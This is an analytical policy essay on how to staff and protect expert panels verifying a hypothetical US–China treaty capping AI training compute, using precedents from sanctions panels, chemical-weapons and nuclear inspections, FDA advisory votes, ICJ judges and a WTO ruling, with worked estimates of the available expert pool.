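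The panel's composition had worked fairly well while its main subject was a third country, but it failed when a permanent member became a subject too. Under a treaty between the United States and China, the powers supplying the experts would probably be the subjects of every serious case from the start. Such a treaty should at least not give either country an easy way to end the panel. If the panel continued by default, a government that wanted to stop it would have to withdraw from the treaty, which is much more visible and has more serious consequences than blocking a renewal.

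The treaty could also let a member who disagrees attach a dissent but not hold up the report, as on the UN's AI panel. This would have dealt with the Chinese refusal to sign in 2011. It would not have prevented Russia's intervention in 2018, because Russia put pressure on the panel from outside, and a member who fears for their career at home may agree to a weaker text without recording a dissent.

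In October 2024 eleven countries set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team: the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The team sits outside the UN, so Russia cannot veto it, and it has no Russian or Chinese members who could weaken its reports. Its first report, in May 2025, was about military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, which the old panel would have struggled to cover frankly.

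The new team gained freedom, and it kept some continuity because several of its members had supplied experts to the old panel. But it lost the Russian and Chinese experts who had made the old panel useful to both sides, and Russia and China have no reason to accept findings from eleven countries aligned with Washington. Asia Business Daily's *Rejection of Extension for North Korea Sanctions Expert Panel Term* reports that North Korea's ambassador to the UN had predicted that any successor panels would "self-terminate over time". He was wrong at least in the short term, since the team published a second report in October 2025.

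Something similar could follow the collapse of a US–China panel. American allies could go on watching Chinese data centres using satellites, chip sales records and defectors' testimony, and China could organise its own group to watch American ones. Either group might be right, but neither could get the other side's activity logs, and a neutral government would have to choose between their reports. The North Korea team could work without North Korea's cooperation because much of the trade it tracked passed through ports, ships and banks elsewhere. AI monitors might have less to observe from outside, because a training run can take place entirely inside one building.

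### No experts from the great powers in Syria

In March 2013 the Syrian government accused rebels of using chemical weapons at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. Britain and France wanted the UN to investigate allegations against the government too. Russia supported the Syrian government, while the United States, Britain and France opposed it, so an expert from any of those four countries would have aroused suspicion. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon chose a Swedish scientist, Åke Sellström, to lead the investigation.

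Good evidence suggests that Ban's staff meant to exclude nationals of all five permanent members. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said on the record that the UN had told Russia it "preferred to have a team which would exclude" them (Agence France-Presse, in The Local). Diplomats told Reuters the same thing, and that they expected the experts to come from the Nordic countries, Latin America and Asia (Jewish Journal, *U.N. hopes chemical arms team deploys to Syria soon*, 2013).

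It is less certain whether the UN applied the rule without exception. The mission's final report, which Ban sent to the Security Council in *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), names 19 members but gives a nationality only for Sellström.

The UN also did not publicly explain the exclusion. Reuters' sources mentioned neutrality, but as the reason for a different rule, under which the mission would establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not who. The wish to look neutral presumably explains the choice of nationalities as well. In the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2013), a UN spokesman stressed that the mission was technical and not a criminal investigation, but did not mention nationality.

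Churkin had wanted Russian and Chinese experts on the team. Inner City Press (2013), a blog that covers the UN, reported that he asked why the UN didn't also leave out everyone from NATO if it was going to leave out permanent members. The question was self-serving but fair. A German or Dutch expert came from an ally of three of the excluded countries, while Russia had far fewer allies with experts to offer. The laboratories that analysed the mission's samples were in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. None of these countries is a permanent member, but Germany and the Netherlands belonged to NATO at the time.

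The same argument would arise over AI if anyone proposed excluding American and Chinese experts. Excluding only those two groups would favor whichever country has more allies with skilled engineers, so China could ask why British, Canadian, Dutch, Japanese and South Korean experts should stay. Removing them too would leave the panel with very little of the experience it needs.

### What the exclusion cost

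The mission to Syria lost little expertise, because skilled people were available elsewhere. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the worldwide ban, and the World Health Organization already had rosters of specialists they could call on at short notice. Sellström had been a chief inspector with UNSCOM and had advised the chairmen of UNSCOM and UNMOVIC, so he brought experience from Iraq.

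The mission could also consult people it could not appoint. According to its own chronology (United Nations, 2013), its members met officials and technical experts from France, Russia, Britain, the United States and other countries between April and October 2013. Those experts could share what they knew but had no part in writing the conclusions, much like a manufacturer's engineers in an air accident investigation.

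An AI panel could consult American and Chinese engineers in the same way, but its members would find the answers harder to judge. A Finnish or Swiss chemist can check a claim about the nerve agent sarin in a well-equipped laboratory at home, but a computer scientist from either country may have no way to test conflicting accounts of how efficiently a large cluster can run. Excluding both powers from the panel therefore works best for the parts of a case that need only ordinary skills.

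In Syria, the exclusion settled the argument about who should serve fairly quickly. Ban named Sellström on 26 March, and a day later Nesirky (2013), in *Highlights of the Noon Briefing*, confirmed that the Syrian government had accepted him. Churkin complained about the exclusion but said the main thing was for the team to be as objective as possible.

Even after the team was accepted, it had to wait for access to Syria. Its members gathered in The Hague on 2 April but did not reach Damascus until 18 August, while the Syrian government and the UN negotiated the terms, including which allegations the mission would investigate. A treaty that settled every question about staffing could still face the same delay in getting inspectors into a data centre, so its negotiators would need to fix the terms of access in advance.

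Without waiting for the UN, Syria let Russian experts take samples at Khan al-Assal, and in July Churkin gave Ban a Russian analysis that blamed the rebels. The United States, France and Britain doubted the analysis, according to a news report reposted by Derechos. The chemists' Russian nationality and Syria's invitation were enough for the three governments to set the work aside, whatever its quality. China would probably respond the same way to a report on an American cluster by American government engineers.

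Russian officials criticized even the neutral team, calling its September report one-sided. A UN spokesman answered that inspectors had meticulously documented the handling of every sample from collection to analysis (The Moscow Times, 2013). This was a better answer than another assurance of neutrality, because critics could examine the records. Even an AI panel with impeccable members would need a record of who copied each log, when, and from which machine.

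An AI panel could not make itself more acceptable through the other part of the compromise, which was to avoid naming the violator. In a civil war, either side might have fired the weapon, so investigators could confirm that someone had used sarin without saying who. A computing cluster has a known operator, so a finding that a forbidden training run took place there would implicate the operator even if the panel named no one.

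### The right to refuse a nuclear inspector

The IAEA employs its own inspectors, as UNMOVIC did, but under its standard inspection agreement a state must consent to each inspector assigned there. The state can object when the agency proposes a name or at any time afterwards, without giving a reason, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the agency's head can refer the matter to its 35-state board of governors. Governments had no comparable right to refuse individual members of the UN's AI panel.

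The right gives a government some protection when it lets foreigners into its most sensitive sites. If its security service suspects that an inspector is a spy, the government can remove that person quietly, without proving the suspicion or revealing its source. Without such protection, many governments might refuse inspections altogether. Iran had no American or British inspectors by 2023, according to a diplomat quoted in Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023), and the agency had still been able to send experienced people there.

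On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval from several more inspectors, having removed another experienced one shortly before. According to the *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (Grossi, 2023), Iran had now removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. These inspectors had "unique knowledge" of enrichment, the process that can turn uranium into fuel or, taken further, into material for a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, conceded that the agreement formally permitted the step but called it "disproportionate and unprecedented".

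Iran's foreign ministry described the decision as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). The diplomat quoted in Dawn said that Iran had removed all the French and German members of the team. These accounts suggest that Iran was punishing the inspectors' governments and had no particular complaint about the inspectors themselves. The inspectors worked for the IAEA, not for the French or German government, so direct employment, UNMOVIC's remedy, did not protect them.

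The damage is hard to measure from outside. Grossi said in September that the decision affected inspections "in a direct and severe way", and two months later he still called it a "very serious blow", according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023). The agency had an interest in stressing the loss because it wanted Iran to reverse the decision, and so did the four Western governments that issued a joint statement in its support. The basic complaint is still plausible. The agency could send other inspectors and make as many visits as before, but those inspectors would be less likely to notice something odd in an enrichment plant, and the number of inspections would not show this.

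The safeguard against repeated refusals did not help. Grossi told the board in November that Iran's actions were contrary to the cooperation the agreement required, but the board took no action against Iran at that meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. Governments on such boards have many reasons to avoid a confrontation over personnel, and it is awkward for them to act against a state for using a legal right.

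After a few visits, the inspected state's officials also know which inspectors ask difficult questions. A cheating government would most like to remove those inspectors, and a right of objection lets it do so. Inspectors know this, and if the host can end their assignment without giving a reason, they have a motive to be tactful. METR admitted that a similar motive, its wish to stay on good terms with developers, had affected how it wrote about OpenAI.

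Unlimited objections would shrink an AI roster much faster than they shrank the IAEA's team. Suppose the roster included 30 people who had planned very large training runs, and two rival governments each removed a third of them. Washington would mostly object to people with ties to China, and Beijing to people with ties to the United States, so the two lists would hardly overlap. Only about ten people would remain, and some of them might be unavailable or have worked for the accused company.

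The parties could keep the protection against spies and reduce this damage by allowing each government a small, fixed number of unexplained objections when experts join the roster. A government that objected after a case had begun would have to give its reasons in confidence to an official from neither side, who would rule on the objection. This would not satisfy a security service that refused to reveal its sources, and its government might still keep the expert out of the building.

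The limit should also apply to each skill separately. Otherwise, a government allowed to refuse only four people out of a hundred could refuse the only four who can tell when code has been built to fool a re-run. An objection to one of them could take effect only after both governments had approved a replacement with the same skill. The IAEA had no such protection in 2023, so Iran was able to remove much of the agency's knowledge of its enrichment plants in a single day.

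## Whether ties to a firm, a state or an earlier opinion change judgements

Most selection rules allow experts to be excluded without proof that they are biased. Iran did not have to show that any nuclear inspector had treated it unfairly when it refused inspectors in 2023, and the EU bars AI companies' employees from its scientific panel because they might be biased. Such exclusions deprive a panel of knowledge, so it matters how much these ties change experts' conclusions. This can't be measured for AI treaty panels because none exist. But researchers have counted the votes of American drug advisers and of judges at the International Court of Justice, and in 2008 a trade tribunal ruled on two scientists who had already helped to give an official answer to the question in dispute.

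### Drug advisers and the companies that pay them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts whether it should approve a new drug. Members disclose their financial interests, and transcripts record their votes. Researchers can compare the votes of members who have ties to the company behind the drug (the sponsor) with the votes of members who have none.

Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) did this for 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It reports the results as odds ratios. To make these easier to read, the last column of the table converts them to the percentage of the time that tied members would vote for a drug on which untied members were evenly split.

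| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to untied members | Votes for the sponsor if untied members split 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the sponsor | 1.49 | 60% |
| Only to the sponsor, through a seat on its advisory board | 4.97 | 83% |
| To both the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |

Chance could easily explain the figure of 1.16, but probably not the other two. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), a press release about the study, adds that members who owned shares only in the sponsor, or gave paid talks only for it, also favoured it. Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors voted for the sponsor less often than members with no ties.

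The striking result for advisory boards may reflect whom companies choose rather than any effect of the seat, because a company will tend to pick doctors who already think well of its drug. If so, a doctor who resigned from the board before the meeting would still favour the drug, and a cooling-off period would do little to reduce the bias. An appointing body could still treat the seat as a warning sign.

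The members with ties on both sides may have had offsetting interests, which is the theory behind the ozone committees. Or perhaps experts whom several companies want to hire depend less on any one company. The difference between 1.49 and 1.16 is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

Other researchers have mostly found a weaker relationship between ties and votes, or none. A study the FDA commissioned in 2009 found no statistically significant relationship, according to the Milbank press release. Researchers who examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 found a weak relationship for some kinds of tie. They calculated that excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but would not have reversed the majority at any of them.

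Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, found no association between ties to the sponsor and how members voted, across 476 votes on drugs for the digestive system. But only 33 of those votes came from members with such a tie, and the odds ratio of 1.18 had a margin of error from 0.56 to 2.39. That range includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and Pham-Kanter's 1.49, so the two studies do not really conflict. Khan and colleagues also cite two studies of other committees, with data up to 2014, that found no link.

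Tighter rules may explain some of the later results. A 2007 law limited the FDA's ability to let members with conflicts of interest take part, and from 2006 onwards no voter on the digestive-drug committee had a tie to a sponsor. If the FDA had already removed the members most likely to be swayed, researchers would find little bias among those who remained. A finding of little bias could therefore mean either that the rules worked or that they were never needed.

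Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (2020) pooled four studies of advisory committees. Favourable recommendations were 20% more common where there were financial conflicts, with a margin of error from 1% less common to 45% more common. Most of the studies in the full review, which also covered guidelines and opinion pieces, compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as the drug they discussed.

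The evidence is much stronger for people who speak at the meetings but do not vote. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed results for voting members, but public speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Some of this difference must arise because companies recruit speakers who already favour their drugs. GAO, which audits for the US Congress, found in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) that some speakers at meetings about opioids disclosed that the drug's maker had asked them to come or paid for their travel. An AI panel would hear from the accused developer's engineers in much the same way, and it should expect their testimony to reflect their ties more strongly than any panel member's vote.

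Excluding experts with ties can also backfire. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for drug approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely under a broader one. A member's level of expertise predicted votes better than either definition. They also found that after Congress passed a law that in effect removed members with conflicts, average expertise on committees fell sharply and votes for approval rose, the opposite of what critics of the drug industry wanted. The law was not necessarily the cause, since the drugs under review may have changed over the same period. But a similar loss of expertise would be especially harmful to an AI treaty panel, because far fewer people are qualified to serve on one than in medicine.

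A treaty panel would probably also be smaller than an FDA committee, so one tied member would matter more. Suppose untied members are equally likely to vote either way, and one member favours the accused company as strongly as Pham-Kanter's advisory-board members favoured theirs. The company's chance of winning a majority then rises from 50% to about 57% on a panel of 15, and to about 62% on a panel of five. Both figures assume that members don't influence one another's votes, so a persuasive tied member could raise the company's chance further. The finding that conflicts never reversed an FDA majority is therefore only mildly reassuring.

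### Judges and their home countries

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has 15 permanent judges, each from a different country. They can sit in cases that involve their own country. If a country in a case has no judge of its nationality on the court, it may appoint an ad hoc judge for that case.

Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, analysed the court's cases from 1946 to 2004 and found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them. Judges voted for their home or appointing state about 90% of the time, according to Ma and Guo's summary of the study in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* (2017). When their own state was not involved, judges tended to favour states that resembled it, above all in wealth.

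A single vote for the home state does not show that a judge is biased, because the home state is sometimes right. In 2014 the International Court of Justice upheld Australia's claim against Japanese whaling in the Antarctic by 12 votes to 4. The Japanese judge dissented, but so did judges from France, Morocco and Somalia, who had no national reason to help Japan. A year later the court rejected Croatia's genocide claim against Serbia by 15 votes to 2. Croatia's ad hoc judge and the Brazilian judge dissented.

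Researchers therefore have to look for a pattern over many cases. Ma and Guo compared judges whose state was a party with judges whose state was not, using cases from 2005 to 2016. They again found strong evidence that judges favour their home or appointing states, and also that judges favour states with the same majority language as their home country.

The pattern has possible causes other than loyalty, and the most important is selection. A government appoints an ad hoc judge after the dispute has begun, so it can look for a lawyer whose known views suit its case. That lawyer could vote sincerely and still side with the government nearly every time. In an older study that Ma and Guo describe, Il Ro Suh found that between 1922 and 1967 ad hoc judges took their government's side in 108 of 119 votes, or 91%, while permanent judges did so about 70% of the time. The gap is consistent with selection,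 but also with a simpler explanation, that a lawyer hired for a single case feels less obliged to be neutral than a permanent judge.

Neither theory explains why judges should favour countries that resemble their own. Favouring countries with a similar level of wealth suggests a shared outlook, perhaps from similar legal training or similar ideas about how the world should work. If so, requiring judges to serve in a personal capacity and take no instructions will not remove the bias, because it does not come from instructions.

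Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, finds that the judges' shared outlooks follow geopolitics. The study uses divided votes up to January 2023 to place judges on a scale according to who they vote with, then compares their positions with their home countries' positions in UN General Assembly votes. The main division among the judges, as in the Assembly, is between pro-Western and anti-Western positions. Judges disagree more when their countries vote very differently in the Assembly, and judges from more pro-Western countries are less likely to favour an anti-Western state.

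Posner and de Figueiredo found no significant effect of NATO membership, region or the Cold War. Dyevre uses a finer measure and nearly two more decades of cases, which may explain why the results differ. Dyevre's study leaves out unanimous votes, so it shows how judges split when they disagree, but not how often geopolitics decides a case. Even so, it gives some support to the Russian ambassador's complaint that the UN excluded the permanent members' experts from its mission to Syria but allowed some from other NATO states.

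International lawyers have long known that national judges tend to favour their own countries, but some still defend letting them sit in those countries' cases. A judge from the losing country can tell the others when they have misunderstood its argument and make sure the judgment answers it. That makes governments more willing to go to court. A Chinese engineer on an AI panel might do the same for a Chinese company, for example by explaining a local method of scheduling cluster jobs that looks suspicious to foreigners.

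It is unclear how far results about judges apply to engineers. Judges mostly argue about law, where honest people can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. An engineer counting chip-hours has less freedom because colleagues can check the sum. But deciding whether a model performs too well for better tuning to explain it takes a lot of judgement, and the North Korea sanctions panel split along national lines over evidence as well as policy.

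A treaty body could test its own candidates more directly than anyone can test judges. Trainers could give every candidate the same set of logs, with a known answer, and tell a random half that the logs came from an American cluster and the other half that they came from a Chinese one. If the label changed the findings, neither selection nor the merits of the case could be the reason. Candidates would know that no real company was at risk, so the exercise would probably understate their bias in a live dispute, but it would still be better evidence of bias than their nationality.

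### The hormones ruling

No one has counted votes in the same way to find out whether experts defend their earlier opinions. Cochrane found only one study of non-financial interests in medical guidelines. Among the 12 guidelines it covered, those that radiologists helped write were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening, but the sample was so small that chance could explain the difference. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* treats attachment to earlier opinions separately from financial interests and calls it "intellectual bias".

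The fullest discussion comes from a trade dispute about beef. The European Communities, now the EU, had banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against the ban in 1998, and the United States and Canada retaliated against European trade. In 2003 the Europeans adopted a new law based on a new risk assessment and argued that the retaliation should end. A WTO panel consulted several scientists to help it decide whether the science supported the new law.

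Two of the panel's experts, Boisseau and Boobis, had served on JECFA, an expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies that assesses additives and drug residues in food. Boisseau was a member when JECFA assessed all six hormones, and chaired its 1999 session. Boobis helped to assess four of them and to write the reports. International standards for five of the hormones were based on JECFA's work. The European side argued mainly that this work used outdated data and an unsuitable method, so the panel was asking two of JECFA's leading members about an assessment that rejected their own.

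The panel knew this and kept them despite repeated European objections. It said that excluding them would deprive everyone of internationally recognised specialists, and that it needed people who knew JECFA's assessments intimately. JECFA worked by consensus, so its reports were not the work of any one member. The panel also argued that scientists regularly review work that contradicts their own, and that doubting their objectivity would mean doubting peer review.

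The WTO's Appellate Body rejected these arguments in *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), though they are good ones. A panel must not appoint an expert if there is an objective basis for concluding that the expert's independence or impartiality is likely to be affected, or for "justifiable doubts" about it. Those doubts need proper evidence, and a disclosed interest does not automatically exclude an expert.

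The WTO Appellate Body based its reasoning largely on the questions the panel had asked the two scientists. The panel could have asked them only to explain JECFA's reports. Instead, it asked whether the European assessment was adequate, and it relied on their answers. Boisseau judged the European assessment against JECFA's own limits for safe daily intake. When the Americans asked whether there was enough evidence to assess five of the hormones, Boobis answered that he could speak for JECFA, and that "in our view we had enough information". The Appellate Body thought that anyone in this position would naturally tend to defend JECFA's approach, whether or not the reports had been a compromise. It found that the panel had denied the Europeans due process and had therefore failed to make an objective assessment.

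The Appellate Body's ruling is about fairness, so it does not show that either scientist was wrong. Boisseau and Boobis may have believed in JECFA's method because it was the best available, in which case they would have given the same answers with no reputation to protect. To measure any bias, a researcher would have to compare their answers with those of toxicologists who had never worked for JECFA, which the Appellate Body did not need to do.

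Two other objections failed, and they are just as useful to anyone writing rules for AI. One was that Boisseau had told the French Senate in 1996 that three of the hormones posed no danger to public health, but he was talking about medical uses, not growth promotion. The other was that Boobis had received money from pharmaceutical companies, but the Europeans offered no evidence linking those companies to makers of veterinary drugs or the hormones. The Appellate Body expected any real expert to hold views, even very strong ones. It objected to the scientists because they had taken part in the assessments under dispute.

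Boisseau's declaration of interests disclosed very little. He wrote that, as a former civil servant, he had no conflict of interest, and he did not mention JECFA. The Appellate Body said that experts should supply the facts and let the panel decide whether there is a conflict. It accepted his disclosure only because his CV listed the JECFA work.

The ruling could exclude nearly everyone qualified, because official committees recruit the leading specialists in a field. The more often such committees study a question, the fewer specialists remain who have not taken part. The same reasoning would bar the scientists who wrote the European assessment from judging it. The Appellate Body admitted that panels often struggle to find experts who are both competent and acceptable to the parties, but it held that this difficulty could not override the parties' right to a fair process.

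The test depends on what the expert did and what the panel asks, so it is narrower than the objection suggests. A toxicologist who had joined JECFA later to assess other substances would have had a much weaker link to the dispute. A panel might also hear people like Boisseau as witnesses about how JECFA reached its conclusions, then ask someone else to evaluate the European work. That would require more experts, which might not be possible in a field with very few. The Appellate Body can no longer clarify the matter in new appeals. Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* records that the body lost its quorum in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments.

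AI has the same problem on a smaller scale, because leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio already sit on the UN's and the EU's panels. If a government defended its company by arguing that one of these bodies had set a standard wrongly, the people who led the work on that standard could not judge the argument under the hormones test. They could probably still decide whether a cluster had been training a model in the spring, since none of their earlier reports would be at issue.

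### Shares, silence and public positions

An AI engineer's financial stake can be far larger than those of the drug advisers. In January 2025 the FDA allowed a committee member to take part despite owning between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The agency's reasons, according to GAO, were that it needed the member's expertise and that the stock made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside property. Reuters reported in October 2025 that current and former OpenAI employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a single sale. Many of them probably hold most of their wealth in one company's shares.

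Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, found that committee meetings had weak or statistically insignificant effects on the share prices of the companies involved. A finding that an AI developer had broken a treaty could lower its share price much more, especially if the treaty required it to switch off its chips. If the price fell by a tenth, a panellist with $5 million of the developer's shares would lose $500,000, while the FDA's committee member would lose at most $5,000 from the same fall.

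Studies of drug advisers therefore probably understate how much owning shares would influence an AI panel's judgements, although nobody has data on stakes of this size. The case for making panellists sell their shares in developers is still strong, because a sale removes the financial interest while the panel keeps the expertise. Selling would be harder for someone whose shares are in a private company that restricts sales. A complete ban on indirect holdings would be excessive, since almost anyone with a pension fund owns a little of Microsoft, Google's parent company and Nvidia.

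Shares in several developers could still bias an expert, despite Pham-Kanter's result for members with ties on both sides. An expert with shares in three American developers would gain nothing from a finding that one of them had cheated if all three were then likely to face tighter limits, but could profit from a finding that a Chinese rival had cheated.

Indirect funding is harder to find. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, pointed out that the FDA had paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives whose organisations take money from drug companies than to its scientific members. The close equivalents in AI are evaluators and research institutes whose donors have invested in developers. The hormones ruling suggests that an objecting government would need to show an actual link between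 the donor and the dispute. That protects experts against vague accusations, but the government may be unable to get the evidence unless the declaration form requires it.

A contract can also stop an unbiased expert from criticising a firm. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former employees from the promise.

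Agreements not to criticise a former employer affect what experts may say more than what they think, so little can be learned about them from voting studies. A former employee bound by one could examine the logs, conclude that the company had cheated, and then be unable to sign the finding. Even if the company never enforced the agreement, a cautious engineer would decline to serve. An ordinary declaration of interests would also miss any agreement that the expert was forbidden to mention. A treaty would have to require developers to release anyone on the roster from such agreements in writing before that person was appointed to a case. Trade secrets would need separate protection, because developers have a legitimate reason to keep their code private, though not to hide a treaty violation.

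Public positions on AI risk are the easiest tie to discover and the hardest to judge. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists. An accused developer would certainly object to all three. But support for strict limits is an opinion about policy and weak evidence of how someone would read a power meter. The same is true of a researcher's stated view that such fears are exaggerated.

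Panels can draw a workable line from the hormones ruling by asking how closely an expert's earlier statement matches the question before them. Signing a general statement would not normally be enough to exclude anyone. There is a stronger case for excluding the retired professor who has spent ten years telling journalists that the accused company cheats, because the panel has to decide whether that company cheated. The same applies to an evaluator who concluded in a published report on the disputed model that only a new training run could explain its abilities. That evaluator may be the best-informed person available, and may well be right, but should give evidence to the panel rather than sit on it.

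Many cases will fall between these examples. An expert may have argued for years that tuning alone can hardly improve a model, without ever mentioning the accused company, and the dispute may depend on that point. Excluding everyone with a published view on it would remove most people who have studied it. A panel could appoint two experts known to disagree on it and require each to say, before seeing the logs, what evidence would change their mind. Their colleagues could later check whether they had kept to what they said, although this would not make either expert neutral.

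## A worked example: staffing a panel for a US–China dispute

Suppose the United States and China have signed a treaty that caps the computing power used in any one AI training run. One government accuses a company in the other country of exceeding the cap. The company says the cluster in question was answering customers' queries, and a panel of nine has to decide whether it broke the cap. To avoid bias, the two governments agree to exclude all American and Chinese citizens, as well as anyone who works for a developer, owns shares in one or left one in the past two years. There is a good argument for each rule, but together they may leave fewer than nine people who have ever worked on a frontier training run.

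### Counting the pool

Nobody publishes a count of such people, but some developers list the contributors to a model. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model names about 200 people, Meta's paper on Llama 3 more than 500 and Google's paper on Gemini 2.5 more than 3,000. The lists are broad, and DeepSeek's includes data labellers and business staff, so the number who planned a training run, kept it going or led the tuning afterwards must be much smaller. The table assumes between 100 and 600 per developer, including those who have since left.

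It also assumes between 8 and 15 developers. The count should include Chinese companies, because the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmarks in October, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

| Who is left (assumed shares: low, middle, high) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
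| Everyone with frontier training experience (8 × 100, 12 × 250, 15 × 600) | 800 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| No longer employed by any developer (10%, 15%, 20%) | 80 | 450 | 1,800 |
| Own no shares in a developer (25%, 40%, 60%) | 20 | 180 | 1,080 |
| Left more than two years ago (30%, 40%, 50%) | 6 | 72 | 540 |
| Neither American nor Chinese (10%, 20%, 30%) | 1 | 14 | 162 |
| Can get access to the evidence (25%, 50%, 75%) | 0 | 7 | 122 |

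Every input is an assumption, and each percentage applies to the people left in the row above. The nationality figures have some support from the think tank MacroPolo, which found that in 2022 about a quarter of the top AI researchers working in the United States had earned their first degree outside the United States and China. The share would be lower at Chinese developers, and some of the foreigners in the United States have presumably become citizens since. The starting totals are probably a little high, because someone who has worked for two developers counts twice.

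The estimates range from too few candidates to fill one seat in the low case to enough to fill the panel thirteen times over in the high case, so the middle figure of seven is not very reliable. Negotiators could narrow the range fairly easily by asking each developer, in confidence, how many people had held certain jobs and how many of them had left.

The exclusions also overlap, so multiplying rates that were measured separately could give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose that 60% of the 450 former employees in the middle case own shares and 60% left within the past two years, which is 270 people in each group. If the two traits are unrelated, 72 people have neither, as in the table. If the same 270 people have both, 180 remain. If the groups overlap as little as possible, every person is in at least one and nobody remains. The actual number is probably between 72 and 180, since people who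 left recently have had less time to sell their shares. That would raise the final figure above 7, but to less than 18.

### Easing the rules

Most of the nine panelists do not need to have trained a frontier model. The panel could reserve three seats for people who have, and give two to specialists in chip accounting, two to experts in computer security and software forensics, one to a tester of models, and one to a chair experienced in interviewing witnesses. A pool of seven candidates could then be enough to fill the first three seats, if most of them were willing and neither government objected.

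The treaty could also admit former employees who sell their shares and shorten the cooling-off period to one year. The next table assumes that half of the shareholders are able and willing to sell, which may be optimistic for shares in private companies. The last two rows use the same percentages as before.

| Who is left under the easier rules | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No longer employed by any developer | 80 | 450 | 1,800 |
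| Own no shares, or will sell them | 50 | 315 | 1,440 |
| Left more than a year ago (50%, 65%, 75%) | 25 | 205 | 1,080 |
| Neither American nor Chinese | 3 | 41 | 324 |
| Can get access to the evidence | 1 | 20 | 243 |

The middle estimate roughly triples, from 7 to 20. The experts' knowledge would also be less out of date, since computing power that doubles every five months grows about fivefold in one year but 28-fold in two. But the low estimate is still only one person, so these two changes would not give a treaty enough experts if the pessimistic assumptions were right.

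In the middle case, the nationality rule is the most restrictive after the ban on current employees, because it removes four people in five. Each government could instead appoint one of its own citizens to a frontier seat, as states without a judge of their nationality do at the International Court of Justice. Two of the three seats would then be easy to fill. The appointees would probably vote for their own sides, and their votes would cancel out. But the other seven members would have only one neutral colleague who could tell them which appointee was wrong.

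Current employees could still help as non-voting advisers, as manufacturers' engineers do in air crash investigations. In the middle case there are 2,550 of them, more than a hundred times the number who could serve as members. Since they would supply the detail, the panel might need only two members with frontier experience instead of three. It could hardly do without any, because advisers from rival companies would contradict each other and someone with that experience would have to judge between them.

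### How objections drain a roster

Suppose that 8 of the 20 people in the middle case (40%) decline to serve. This assumed rate is higher than the 28% of climate reviewers who turned down invitations, since AI engineers have better-paid work available. The remaining 12 join 48 experts with more common skills on a roster of 60, and the treaty lets each government strike four names without giving a reason.

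If each side strikes a different four of the 12 experts who can tell a disguised training run from ordinary customer traffic, only four of them remain. The roster still has 52 names, having lost 13% of its members, but it has lost two-thirds of these experts. Eight random strikes would have removed one or two of them on average. Governments will not strike at random, and although the roster should publish CVs and declarations of interests, these will also show each side whom to strike.

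Four experts would be enough to fill three seats if all of them could always serve. But suppose each has a one-in-four chance of being ill, busy or required to step aside.

| Members with frontier experience that the panel needs | Roster's skilled experts after objections | Chance of filling those seats |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12 (no objections) | 65% |
| 9 | 4 | 0% |
| 3 | 4 | 74% |
| 2, with company advisers | 4 | 95% |
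| 3 | 10 (one strike per side for this skill) | Over 99% |

Requiring too much of every member can prevent a panel from forming. In the first row, a panel that needed nine people with frontier experience would fail to form about a third of the time, even with no objections. With a separate limit for each skill, as in the last row, each government could still remove the one person it most suspected of spying, and the panel could nearly always go ahead.

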